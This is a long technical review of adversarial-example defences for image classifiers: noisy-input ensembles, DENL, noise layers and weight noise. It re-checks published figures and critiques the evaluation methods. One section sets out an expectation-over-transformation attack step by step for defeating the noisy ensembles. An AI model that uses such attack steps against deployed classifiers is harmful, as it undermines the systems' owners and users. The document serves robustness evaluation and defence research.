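To test whether attacks on a single member transfer to the whole ensemble, Liang and Samavi took 15 images and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on each of the fifty members, targeting each of the nine wrong classes. They then gave the ensemble the resulting 15 × 50 × 9 = 6,750 adversarial examples per dataset. Adversarial accuracy is the share the ensemble classified correctly.

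| Attack | Images | Tests | MNIST, no noise | MNIST, noise | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 15 | 6,750 | 90.5% | 86.0% | 89.3% | 88.0% |
| Two superimposed | 30 | 270 | 66.3% | 94.1% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| Three superimposed | 20 | 180 | 22.2% | 72.2% | 88.9% | 88.3% |

Against attacks on one member, noise lowered adversarial accuracy on both datasets. These figures are less precise than the number of tests suggests, because each image accounts for 450 tests. The fall on MNIST amounts to 307 tests, so a single image that went from always right to mostly wrong could have caused it. But the fall is probably real, because Yazdani, Karimi and Samavi (2023) found a similar one on MNIST in *DENL*, with more images and ten members, and they note that it also appears in the journal version of Liang and Samavi's paper.

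Stronger attacks may explain the fall on MNIST. Liang and Samavi measured the size of each attack as the length of the change divided by the length of the original picture, and found that noise produced more large changes on MNIST. A search that has difficulty finding an attack might overshoot, and the larger change would then transfer more easily.

Their figures give this explanation limited support. Weighting the average sizes they report for correct and incorrect answers gives an overall average of 16.4% without noise and 15.6% with it, so the typical attack became slightly smaller, though the sizes spread out in both directions. In the first version, changes of 40% to 50% appeared only when the attack ran through noise, and these may explain some of the extra failures. But that version also compared attacks of equal size, and the noisy ensemble was less accurate than the noise-free one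 for changes between 10% and 30%. Liang and Samavi explained this more simply, saying that the defence adds its own noise to a picture the attacker has already damaged. The same noise lowered members' accuracy on clean pictures by about seven points, so this seems likely to be the main cause.

Liang and Samavi say that noise "clearly reduces transferability" on CIFAR-10, although their ensemble's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.0%. They base this on the number of members that changed their answer to the attacker's target class, which fell across attacks of different sizes. This count leaves out members that changed to another wrong class and ordinary errors caused by the noise. The ensemble's final answers show no such improvement, since the share that matched the target rose from 1.4% to 1.7% and the share of other wrong answers rose from 9.3% to 10.3%.

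Another problem with the count of switched members is that an attack has to work before it can transfer. An appendix describes an attempt to get a picture of a ship classified as an aeroplane. Without noise, each of the fifty members classified the example crafted on it as an aeroplane. With noise, only one did, and 38 still classified theirs as a ship. Examples that usually fail against their own target will also switch few other members. The lower count therefore shows that noise hindered the search on each network, but it is weak evidence about whether the networks share vulnerabilities.

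Liang and Samavi also conclude that adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost the same as the original clean accuracy. With noise, clean accuracy was 90.8% and adversarial accuracy was 88.0%, a gap of 2.8 points. Without noise, the figures were 93.3% and 89.3%, a gap of 4.0 points. The gap narrowed only because noise lowered both accuracies and lowered clean accuracy more.

### Superimposed attacks on MNIST

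The large gains came from a second kind of attack. For each image and each wrong class, Liang and Samavi crafted an adversarial example against every ensemble member, picked the two or three with the smallest changes, and added all of those changes to the image. They expected the combined change to fool other members as well.

Their setup table lists 180 tests for two superimposed examples and 270 for three, but these numbers must have been swapped. Thirty images with nine wrong classes each make 270 tests, and twenty images make 180. The percentages fit only the swapped numbers, since 94.074% is 254 of 270 but not a whole number out of 180, and 88.333% is 159 of 180 but not a whole number out of 270.

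On MNIST without noise, the combined attack lowered the accuracy of an average member from 96.8% to 55.3% with two superimposed examples, and from 95.5% to 21.9% with three. Voting hardly helped in the second case, where the ensemble got 22.2%. The members had trained on separate images, so the attack's success is also strong evidence that separate training data does not give networks separate weaknesses.

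With noise, an average member had 73.0% accuracy against two superimposed examples and 54.3% against three. The vote raised these figures to 94.1% and 72.2%. An appendix repeats the triple attack with a measure based on the largest change to any pixel. In that test, the ensemble's accuracy rose from 18.9% to 76.7%.

These differences are too large to be due to chance, even with so few images. Each image contributes nine tests, and noise increased the number of correct answers on the 270 double attacks by 75, so results must have improved for at least nine of the thirty images. For the triple attack, they must have improved for at least ten of the twenty images.

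But the noise also made the attacks much smaller. The table gives the average size of the change, calculated from the sizes and frequencies that Liang and Samavi report.

| Attack | MNIST, no noise | MNIST, noise | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 16.4% | 15.6% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Two superimposed | 18.1% | 10.4% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| Three superimposed | 26.6% | 15.8% | 4.1% | 3.8% |

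On MNIST, the superimposed changes were about 40% smaller when the attacker worked through noise. The size of the change seems to matter more than whether the ensemble was noisy. With two superimposed examples, the pictures that the ensemble got wrong had an average change of about 25% without noise and 24% with it. With three, the averages were 31% and 29%. Noise mostly reduced the number of attacks with changes that large.

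The way the attack chooses its examples probably explains this. The Carlini–Wagner search keeps the smallest change that has worked so far, and when the network is noisy, a change can appear to work by luck. Suppose the attack has barely altered the handwritten 7, so the logit for "7" is still 2 higher than the logit for "1", and the noise on this difference has a standard deviation of 1. The network will then classify the image as "1" about 2.3% of the time. A search that checks a hundred times has roughly a 90% chance of getting a "1" at least once, and it would then record an almost unchanged picture as a success.

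Picking the two or three smallest changes out of fifty makes the problem worse, because the smallest changes are the most likely to have succeeded by luck. This account also fits another case in the appendix, in which Liang and Samavi tried to turn a 7 into a 0 with the noise on. Only 8 of the fifty members classified the example crafted on them as a 0, and 29 still classified it as a 7. An attacker could avoid this problem by testing each example on several noisy copies before accepting it, or by leaving the noise off.

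The MNIST result shows that input noise can badly mislead a standard attack that doesn't account for it. Defensive distillation did the same through a different mechanism. Showing that the noisy ensemble resists transfer would require testing it against attacks of the same size in both conditions.

Stronger attacks on a vote also exist. A majority vote changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) describes the usual workaround, which is to sum the members' logits and attack the total. It found no systematic study of white-box attacks on majority votes, so it also proposes three further techniques. An attack on the summed logits takes every member into account at each step. Liang and Samavi's superimposed attack is computed on two or three members separately, without testing how the combined change affects the rest.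 A defence could do well against the superimposed attack and still fail against a modest change computed using all fifty networks.

### Superimposed attacks on CIFAR-10

The attacks on CIFAR-10 did so little damage that the noise had almost nothing to prevent. Without noise, the ensemble correctly classified 27 of the 30 clean pictures used for the double attack. At that rate, the ensemble would have scored 243 out of 270 if the attack had had no effect, and it scored 232. For the triple attack, the corresponding scores are 171 and 160 out of 180. Each attack caused only 11 additional errors.

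The differences between the noisy and noise-free ensembles are smaller still. The rise from 85.9% to 87.0% against two superimposed examples comes from a difference of three tests, and the fall from 88.9% to 88.3% against three examples comes from a difference of one test. Both are too small to be evidence that the noise had an effect.

The few cases in which the ensemble chose the attacker's target are not real successes either. In those cases, the attacks changed the pictures by an average of 0.000%, with and without noise, so the members used for the attacks must already have misclassified the original pictures as the target class.

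The small size of the attacks seems to explain the weak results on CIFAR-10 better than anything special about the networks. The attacks were around 4% of the picture's length, compared with 16% to 27% on MNIST, and minimal changes like these, which stop just past the decision boundary, tend to transfer poorly anyway. Liang and Samavi instead take the results as a sign that CIFAR-10 networks are less prone to transfer, which may be true of these attacks. However, the CIFAR-10 members shared all their training images, which would normally make transfer easier than on MNIST, where the members shared none.

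### Letting the ensemble abstain

Liang and Samavi report their highest accuracies for an ensemble that may decline to answer. It uses rank verification, which compares the votes for the leading class with those for the runner-up. The ensemble answers only if a binomial test rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that each of these votes was equally likely to go to either class. With the usual two-sided test, if all fifty votes go to two classes, the ensemble answers when the split is 33 to 17 but declines when it is 32 to 18.

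With this test, the reported accuracy of the noisy ensemble against two superimposed examples rises from 94.1% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 87.0% to 91.6% on CIFAR-10. These percentages exclude pictures on which the ensemble abstained. The 99.1% on MNIST is 99.099% before rounding, which no whole number out of 270 gives, but 220 out of 222 does. Similarly, 83.471% against three superimposed examples on MNIST can only be 101 out of 121, so the ensemble abstained on 59 of the 180 tests, or about a third.

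| Noisy ensemble | Answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all tests | Wrong, of all tests | Wrong if it always answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two | 222 of 270 | 99.1% | 81.5% | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| MNIST, three | 121 of 180 | 83.5% | 56.1% | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two | 215 of 270 | 91.6% | 73.0% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-10, three | 132 of 180 | 98.5% | 72.2% | 1.1% | 11.7% |

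(In the first and last rows, half as many answers would give the same percentage, so the table uses the reading that is kinder to the defence.)

Abstaining more than halves the share of wrong answers in three of the four cases and nearly halves it in the other. That would be valuable where a person could check the doubtful pictures. However, the ensemble also answers 12 to 16 percentage points fewer of the attacked pictures correctly. The published table lists an accuracy of 99.1% on the pictures the ensemble answers beside 94.1% on all of them, but the difference is not a five-point improvement because the two figures cover different sets of pictures.

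The ensemble also abstains when nobody attacks it. For the 15 CIFAR-10 images in the single-member test, clean accuracy with abstention is 99.819%. The other clean figures for the noisy ensembles in that test are consistent with 750 trials, fifty per image. If this figure comes from the same trials, the ensemble made one error and abstained about 26% of the time. Abstaining that often would considerably help an attacker who only wanted to stop the system from answering.

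The 5% level does not limit how often the ensemble is wrong. Against three superimposed examples on MNIST, 20 of the 121 answers that passed the test (17%) were wrong. The binomial calculation treats the votes as independent draws, but the fifty networks all receive the same altered image and share many weaknesses. When an attack transfers well, it moves many votes to the same wrong class, and that class passes the test because its lead is so large.

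## Ten networks with different architectures

Liang and Samavi gave all fifty of their networks the same design and suggested that an ensemble of very different designs might resist transfer better. Yazdani and colleagues tested a modest version of this idea in DENL ("diverse ensemble and noisy logits"). DENL keeps the noisy input and the majority vote but has only ten networks. To make them differ, it varies their architectures and adds a second round of training that penalises similar predictions.

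### Two phases of training

Yazdani and colleagues compared two ensembles of ten networks. In the first, every member has the small convolutional design that Liang and Samavi used. In the second, one member has that design and the other nine are variations on it, with extra convolutional layers, more filters or different numbers of hidden neurons. The experiment therefore tests only differences between similar architectures.

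In the first phase, each member trains alone with cross-entropy loss, at its own temperature between 10 and 100. On CIFAR-10 every member trains on the same 45,000 images, while on MNIST each trains on a separate tenth of 55,000 images. In the second phase, the ten members train together on a shared loss. The MNIST members then use the whole training set, so a change in their results between phases could come from the additional data as well as from the new loss.

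Varying the architectures adds little computing time. *Supplementary Materials for DENL* (Yazdani, Karimi and Samavi, 2023) reports that the first phase on MNIST took about 8,900 seconds for similar architectures and 9,100 for varied ones. The second phase added another 7,000 to 7,700 seconds.

### A loss that penalises agreement

The shared loss, which comes from earlier work by Li and colleagues on ensemble accuracy, is

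L = −(R_TL − λ R_LL)

R_TL measures how closely the members' predictions follow the true labels, R_LL measures how closely those predictions follow each other, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty for agreement between members.

Both terms are averages of Pearson correlations. A correlation is 1 if two lists of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. For a class such as "7", each member has a list of the probabilities it gives to "7" on the training pictures. The correct answers form another list, with 1 for a picture of a 7 and 0 for anything else. R_TL is the correlation between a member's list and the correct answers, averaged over all classes and members. R_LL is the correlation between two members' lists, averaged over all classes and pairs of members.

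Here is a tiny example with four pictures, two classes and three possible members.

| Picture | Correct answer for "7" | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 7 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Second 7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| First 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each member has a correlation of 0.76 with the correct answers. A and B have a correlation of 1 with each other, while A and C have a correlation of 0.16. With λ = 0.4, an ensemble of A and B has a loss of −(0.76 − 0.40) = −0.36, and an ensemble of A and C has a loss of −(0.76 − 0.07) ≈ −0.70. Training lowers the loss, so it favours A and C. This pair is also more accurate, because averaging A and C gives both 7s a probability of 0.6, whereas A and B both get the second 7 wrong.

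At this λ, however, two perfect members would have a loss of −(1 − 0.4) = −0.60, which is worse than the −0.70 for two flawed members that differ. For K members, R_LL cannot fall below (K·R_TL² − 1) / (K − 1). Putting that limit into the loss shows that perfect predictions minimise it only when λ is at most (K − 1) / (2K), which is 0.25 for two members and 0.45 for ten.

Yazdani and colleagues chose λ = 0.4 because it gave the highest adversarial accuracy. This value is just under the limit for ten members, which may be a coincidence, since λ made little difference. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.7, adversarial accuracy ranged only from 94.48% to 96.01% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.34% to 90.39% on MNIST. They say they tuned λ on validation data, but the tuning scores at 0.4 exactly match the final scores for similar architectures, including the error margins. They seem to have used the same measurements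 for both tuning and final evaluation, which would slightly inflate the second phase's results.

The limit on R_LL also means that accurate members cannot differ much. If ten members have an average correlation of 0.95 with the labels, their average correlation with each other must be at least 0.89.

A bigger concern for a defence is that the loss uses only clean training pictures. Different 7s are difficult for members A and C, but the same faint change to a picture might still fool both, and nothing in the loss discourages this.

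### Clean accuracy and the vote

The tables give the results for both ensembles, with and without noise, after each phase. The noise is as strong as in the fifty-network experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.03 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on MNIST. All figures are averages over five folds, training runs that each set aside a different part of the training data.

| CIFAR-10 | Average member, clean | Ensemble, clean | Attack on one member | Two superimposed |
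|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After phase 1** | | | | |
| Similar | 75.46% | 80.75% | 94.48% | 91.81% |
| Similar, noise | 73.86% | 79.49% | 96.06% | 94.65% |
| Varied | 76.15% | 82.98% | 95.11% | 95.34% |
| Varied, noise | 74.08% | 81.31% | 96.32% | 96.47% |
| **After phase 2** | | | | |
| Similar | 75.51% | 80.11% | 96.01% | 92.97% |
| Similar, noise | 73.66% | 79.46% | 97.21% | 96.11% |
| Varied | 76.94% | 82.81% | 96.82% | 96.90% |
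| Varied, noise | 74.24% | 81.01% | 98.29% | 97.46% |

| MNIST | Average member, clean | Ensemble, clean | Attack on one member | Two superimposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After phase 1** | | | | |
| Similar | 97.52% | 99.27% | 89.40% | 31.82% |
| Similar, noise | 91.36% | 98.31% | 80.59% | 82.07% |
| Varied | 97.54% | 98.76% | 90.98% | 33.69% |
| Varied, noise | 90.71% | 97.89% | 81.69% | 84.02% |
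| **After phase 2** | | | | |
| Similar | 97.60% | 98.90% | 90.39% | 32.55% |
| Similar, noise | 91.57% | 97.85% | 82.61% | 83.94% |
| Varied | 98.40% | 98.58% | 91.50% | 34.10% |
| Varied, noise | 91.08% | 97.35% | 83.02% | 86.65% |

On MNIST, voting recovers most of the accuracy that members lose to noise. With similar architectures after the first phase, an average member loses 6.2 percentage points but the ensemble loses only 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the members lose much less, 1.6 points, but the ensemble still loses 1.3. One likely reason is that the MNIST noise makes different members fail on different pictures, so the others can outvote them, while the weaker CIFAR-10 noise mostly changes the outcome on pictures where the vote was already close.

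Varying the architectures improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.2 points. The average member improved by only 0.7 points, so most of the gain came from the vote. This suggests that the varied members differ more in their mistakes on clean images. Even with noise, the varied ensemble (81.31%) did better than the similar ensemble without noise (80.75%).

The results are less favourable on MNIST. Yazdani and colleagues report a single network with a clean accuracy of 99.45%, higher than any of the ensembles, probably because it trained on all the data. The varied ensemble with noise after the second phase misclassifies 2.65% of clean images, nearly five times the single network's 0.55%.

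### Accuracy on attacked pictures

For the attack on one member, Yazdani and colleagues crafted 11,520 examples from 128 test images, one per image for each of the ten members and nine wrong classes. For the superimposed attack, they combined the two smallest changes for each wrong class, as in the fifty-network experiment, and ran 2,304 tests on 256 images. They used Carlini and Wagner's published code, which works on the logits rather than the softmax probabilities.

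On CIFAR-10, noise improved adversarial accuracy in all four comparisons for each attack. On MNIST, it greatly improved accuracy against superimposed attacks, as it had with fifty networks, but lowered accuracy by eight or nine points against attacks on one member.

Yazdani and colleagues conclude from the fall in accuracy on MNIST that noise makes more attacks transfer. The types of error fit the simpler explanation from the fifty-network experiment, that noise adds to the damage the attack has already done. With similar architectures after the first phase, the share of pictures given the attacker's target label rose only from 3.76% to 5.11%, while the share given some other wrong label rose from 6.83% to 14.30%. Most of the additional errors were therefore labels other than the target. An attack on one member can push a picture close to another member's decision boundary without crossing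 it, and random noise can then carry it across. Noise almost never changes the label of a picture that is four standard deviations of the noise from the boundary, but if the attack moves the picture to one standard deviation away, noise changes the label about 16% of the time.

### Counting the pictures that the test left out

The attack tests used only images "correctly classified by the ensemble before the attack". This is a common choice, but it makes the rows of the table hard to compare. A noisy ensemble classifies fewer clean images correctly, and the ones it gets right tend to have larger margins. The test therefore excludes the images worst affected by the noise and scores the noisy ensemble on an easier set.

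Multiplying clean accuracy by adversarial accuracy corrects for this. The product estimates the share of all pictures that the ensemble gets right both before and after the attack. For similar architectures on CIFAR-10 without noise, the product is 80.75% × 94.48% = 76.3%.

| After phase 1 | CIFAR-10, one member | CIFAR-10, superimposed | MNIST, one member | MNIST, superimposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
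| Similar | 76.3% | 74.1% | 88.7% | 31.6% |
| Similar, noise | 76.4% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| Varied | 78.9% | 79.1% | 89.9% | 33.3% |
| Varied, noise | 78.3% | 78.4% | 80.0% | 82.2% |

On CIFAR-10, almost none of the gain from noise against attacks on one member remains. Noise adds 0.1 points for similar architectures and subtracts 0.6 points for varied ones. A test with 128 source images cannot reliably detect differences this small, so these results are best read as showing no measurable effect from noise. Varying the architectures still adds about 2.6 points without noise, mainly because it improved clean accuracy.

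The second phase changes this only slightly. For varied architectures on CIFAR-10, the product for attacks on one member is 80.2% without noise and 79.6% with it. The ensemble behind the complete method's headline figure of 98.29% would therefore do slightly worse over all pictures than the same ensemble without noise.

The calculation assumes that Yazdani and colleagues selected the images separately for each ensemble, with noise turned on for the noisy ensembles. Their wording suggests this but does not confirm it. If they instead used the images that the noise-free ensemble classified correctly for both conditions, the noisy ensemble with similar architectures would classify at least 80.75% × 96.06% = 77.6% correctly, and noise would have a real advantage of about 1.3 percentage points.

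The fifty-network experiment supports the idea that leaving out misclassified images produced the gain. Liang and Samavi kept those images, and noise lowered their CIFAR-10 accuracy against attacks on one member from 89.3% to 88.0%. Dividing each figure by the matching clean accuracy gives a rise instead, from 95.7% to 96.9%, close to the rise that DENL reports.

### Attacks of different sizes

The size of the attacks probably explains the large MNIST gain against superimposed attacks. The selection of images cannot explain it, because clean accuracy was near 100% with and without noise. The next table gives the average size of the change as a percentage of the original image's length, calculated from the sizes and frequencies in the supplement.

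| After phase 1 | CIFAR-10, one member | CIFAR-10, superimposed | MNIST, one member | MNIST, superimposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 3.1% | 3.3% | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Similar, noise | 3.0% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 13.4% |
| Varied | 2.9% | 2.2% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| Varied, noise | 2.8% | 2.4% | 14.9% | 13.1% |

As with fifty networks, crafting the superimposed attacks through noise made them about 40% smaller on MNIST. The noise-free ensemble with similar architectures withstood about a third of its attacks, and the ones it withstood had an average size of 16.3%. Attacks on the noisy ensemble averaged only 13.4%, so the noise-free ensemble might well have withstood most of them too. The rise in the share of attacks withstood, from 31.82% to 82.07%, shows how badly noise weakened this attacker, but is little evidence of how the two ensembles would compare against the same pictures.

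Attack size also complicates the comparison between architectures. On CIFAR-10 after the first phase, varying the architectures raised accuracy against superimposed attacks from 91.81% to 95.34%, but the attacks' changes to the images were also a third smaller. The attacker always uses the two smallest changes, and a varied ensemble may contain one or two members that are unusually easy to fool. A change small enough to fool only those members will often not affect the others' predictions.

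After the second phase, however, the varied ensemble scored 96.90% and the other ensemble 92.97%, even though the attacks on the varied ensemble were slightly larger (2.6% compared with 2.2%). This is the study's best evidence that varied architectures help against transfer on CIFAR-10. The result doesn't depend on noise, since neither ensemble used it.

### Why minimal examples are easy to undo

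All these attacks used a confidence parameter κ of 0, so each adversarial example lies almost exactly on the decision boundary of the attacked member. Such examples are fragile, which may also explain any benefit from noise.

Suppose the boundary is flat near the picture and the example lies a distance d beyond it. Only the part of the noise that points straight across the boundary matters, and it has a standard deviation of σ, the same as the noise on each pixel. The chance that noise carries the example back to the correct side is

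P(undone) = Φ(−d / σ)

| Distance past the boundary ÷ σ | Chance that noise undoes the attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

When d is zero, the chance is one half for any σ. Even noise far too weak to see would undo half of these examples on the member they were made for, which would not show whether the noise was a good defence. An attacker could remove most of this effect by moving the example further past the boundary. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.03, moving it another 0.06 would reduce the chance to 2.3%. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average change of 0.60 on distilled CIFAR-10 networks, so this would make the change only about 10% larger. On MNIST, the same protection against noise would add 1.0 to a change of 2.2, making it about 45% larger. MNIST noise might therefore force an informed attacker to make substantially larger changes,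 though a person could still read many of the altered digits.

Minimal examples transfer poorly even without noise. An example that stops at one member's boundary fools another member only if that member's boundary is nearer in the same direction. An attack on one member is guaranteed to change only one of the ten votes, so a score of 94% against it mostly reflects the weakness of the attack. Sadig and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later used three attacks that may change every pixel by up to 0.03, two of which do not try to minimise the change. Crafted on one member at a time, these attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the group's own noisy ensemble on CIFAR-10. That ensemble differs from DENL, so the figure does not measure DENL's weakness, but it shows how much a high score can depend on the choice of attack.

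Yazdani and colleagues report that a single network without noise got 0% of the examples crafted on it right, but they give no matching figure for a single network with noise, which would have been a useful control. If noise alone raised that score to 50%, the improvement would not come from differences between members. Liang and Samavi's results suggest that noise alone may help. When they superimposed two changes on CIFAR-10 pictures, the average member's accuracy before voting rose from 66.5% without noise to 72.3% with it, although the attacks in the noisy condition were also smaller.

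### Testing with high confidence

A better experiment would be to craft adversarial examples on the noise-free members at several values of κ and test all four ensembles on the same examples. Every ensemble would then face changes of the same size, and noise would not interfere with the attacker's search. The values of κ would have to suit each member, because members trained at different temperatures probably have logits of very different sizes.

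If noise helps because the adversarial examples are fragile, the noisy and noise-free ensembles should score about the same on examples well past the boundary, and the noisy ones might do worse because of their lower clean accuracy. If the noisy ensembles kept their advantage, noise would be doing more than undoing borderline examples. The same test could show whether the benefit of varied architectures is real. If high-confidence examples fooled the varied ensemble as often as the similar one, the different designs would have changed the members' mistakes on clean pictures without giving them different weaknesses.

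## Attacks that average over the randomness

An attacker can beat a noisy classifier by pushing an adversarial example so far past the decision boundary that the noise rarely brings it back. But the attacker has to guess how far to push, and a cautious guess changes the image more than necessary. Expectation over transformation (EOT) avoids this guesswork by drawing the noise many times, averaging the gradients or scores, and attacking the average. EOT works against noise on the image, inside the network or on the logits, as long as the attacker can generate the same kind of noise.

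### How the averaging works

A noisy classifier gives a range of outputs for the same picture x, one for each random draw η. EOT relies on the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇E[f(x + η)] = E[∇f(x + η)]

Here E is the average over the noise, and f is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce, such as the score for "7" minus the score for "1" on the handwritten 7. At each step, the attacker draws k new samples of the noise, computes the gradient of f for each, averages the gradients and changes the picture slightly in the direction that lowers f.

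Suppose an attacker wants to reduce the lead of "7", and brightening one pixel changes that lead at rates of −3.1, +1.9, −0.4, −2.8 and +0.9 on five noisy copies of the picture. An attacker who saw only the second copy would darken the pixel. Averaging all five gives −0.7, so the attacker would brighten it instead.

Five draws may still give the wrong answer. If the true average rate is −1 and single draws have a standard deviation of 3, averaging more draws shrinks the error as follows.

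| Draws per step | Typical error of the average | Chance of changing the pixel the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 15% |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.04% |

The error in the averaged gradient falls with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. In practice an attacker rarely needs a very precise gradient, because the noise also cancels between steps. It pushes a pixel up on one step and down on another, while the true gradient keeps pushing it the same way.

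The same procedure would work against Liang and Samavi's ensemble of fifty networks with noisy inputs. The attacker would look for a change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · (average of fⱼ(x + δ + η) over the members j and the draws of η)

where fⱼ is the Carlini–Wagner difference between logits, computed on member j. One attack on the handwritten 7 might go like this:

1. Draw ten noise images and add each one to the current version of the picture.
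2. Run all fifty members on the ten noisy copies and compute the gradient of the objective each time, which gives 500 gradients.
3. Average the 500 gradients and change the picture by a small step.
4. Repeat with new noise, perhaps 1,000 times.
5. Submit the result to the whole ensemble under ten new draws of the noise, and accept it only if the vote is "1" every time.

The last step matters as much as the averaging because it screens out changes that succeed by luck. If a noisy network classifies a barely altered 7 as a "1" on 2.3% of draws, the image has less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of passing ten checks in a row.

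The whole attack takes half a million gradient computations per picture, which is manageable for networks this small. An attacker could reduce the computation by a factor of ten by using five randomly chosen members at each step. None of the tests of noisy logits discussed so far used an attack like this, so they don't show how much of the ensembles' measured accuracy would survive it.

### Obfuscated gradients

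EOT dates from 2017 and became well known the next year through *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The paper examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design deprived the attacker of a useful gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples. The paper's attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

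Randomness can obfuscate a gradient because the gradient from a single draw is a poor estimate of the average. A defence can also obfuscate gradients by including a non-differentiable step, or by chaining so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker in the study knew the network and the noise distribution, but not the random numbers the defence would draw.

Stochastic activation pruning defends a network by setting some of each layer's outputs to zero at random and scaling up the rest. Its designers had tested it against an attack that takes one step along the gradient from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues instead summed the gradients from ten draws at every step and fixed a numerical fault in the gradient computation. Their attack changed each pixel by at most 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Accuracy was still below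 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

Another defence, by Xie and colleagues, enlarges each ImageNet picture by a random amount, up to about 10%, and places it at a random position on a slightly larger blank background, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues attacked a small fixed set of these, which left 32.8% accuracy on pictures that the network had originally classified correctly, and they dismissed an attack on many more combinations as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, even under the ten-out-of-ten standard, and every attack produced the chosen wrong label. The attacker needs only a sample of the combinations, because the error of an average depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on the number of possible outcomes.

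Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a defence is hiding gradients:

- Attacks that take one step do better than attacks that take many.
- Attacks without access to the gradients do better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fail.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- Allowing larger changes does not make attacks succeed more often.

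In each case, a stronger attacker does no better than a weaker one, or does worse, which should not happen if the attack is working properly.

Liang and Samavi's appendix appears to show the third sign. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so it could in principle replace the whole picture with one from the target class. Yet with noise switched on, most of the examples in the appendix failed even on the ensemble members they were crafted on. The evidence is only two pictures, but it suggests that the noise disrupted the attack's search more than it removed adversarial examples.

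Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples crafted against it, held up in the study. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.031. It showed none of the warning signs, and it needs no randomness after training.

### Noise layers

Two defences from 2018 put the noise inside the network. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues wanted the benefits of an ensemble without storing many networks. Their method adds fresh Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer of a single network, during training and use. It runs the network several times on each image, with each run acting as a different ensemble member, and averages the probabilities. On CIFAR-10 the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the image and 0.1 at later layers, and the method averaged fifty runs.

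The network has to train with the noise. When Liu and colleagues added noise to a network trained without it, accuracy on clean pictures fell to about 20%. When they also added noise during training, clean accuracy was at least about 90%, compared with 92% for the undefended network. This lower bound comes from the weakest attack in their main comparison, where accuracy was 90.00% and a picture counted as correct only if the network also classified the original correctly.

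They used an untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack and adjusted its objective to take account of the noise.

| Attack constant c | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.38% | 8.93% | 5.06% | 3.56% | 2.19% |
| Defensive distillation | 49.88% | 17.69% | 4.56% | 3.13% | 1.44% |
| Noise layers | 90.00% | 86.06% | 79.44% | 67.19% | 34.75% |

The paper's main figure of 86% comes from the second column, where c is fixed rather than raised until the attack works. With a small c, the attack therefore fails on pictures that it could have altered a little more. Accuracy falls to 34.75% at c = 0.2, and at much higher values none of the defences works. The table shows that the attacker needs larger changes, which is a real benefit, but not that 86% of pictures are safe from this attacker.

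Averaging fifty runs raised accuracy by about eight percentage points over a single run when c was below 0.4, but lowered it when c was above 1. Liu and colleagues suspect that a strong attack fools most of the noisy runs, so averaging removes the occasional lucky correct answer. The same thing happened in the calculations for direct logit noise.

### Noise on the weights

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, proposed an even simpler method, which trains a network as usual and then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to its weights for each query. Clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 99.3% on MNIST.

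They claimed an improvement in adversarial accuracy of up to 74.2 percentage points on MNIST, for untargeted attacks with a confidence of κ = 0. They also crafted examples at higher confidence, always on the network without noise. The noisy-logit ensembles lack this kind of test. The table gives their results for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten repeats with 1,000 random test images each.

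| Confidence κ | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, no noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Noise on the weights | 69.7% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| Vote of ten separately trained networks | 87.3% | 84.5% | 79.2% | 63.7% |
| Average size of the change | 0.332 | 0.510 | 0.705 | 1.153 |

Noise on the weights protected the network only against examples that stopped at the decision boundary. Most of the protection was gone at κ = 5, and virtually all of it at κ = 10, even though the attacker never sampled the noise. The 7.1% at κ = 20 breaks the pattern and may be a misprint. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 66.3% at κ = 0 to zero at κ = 5.

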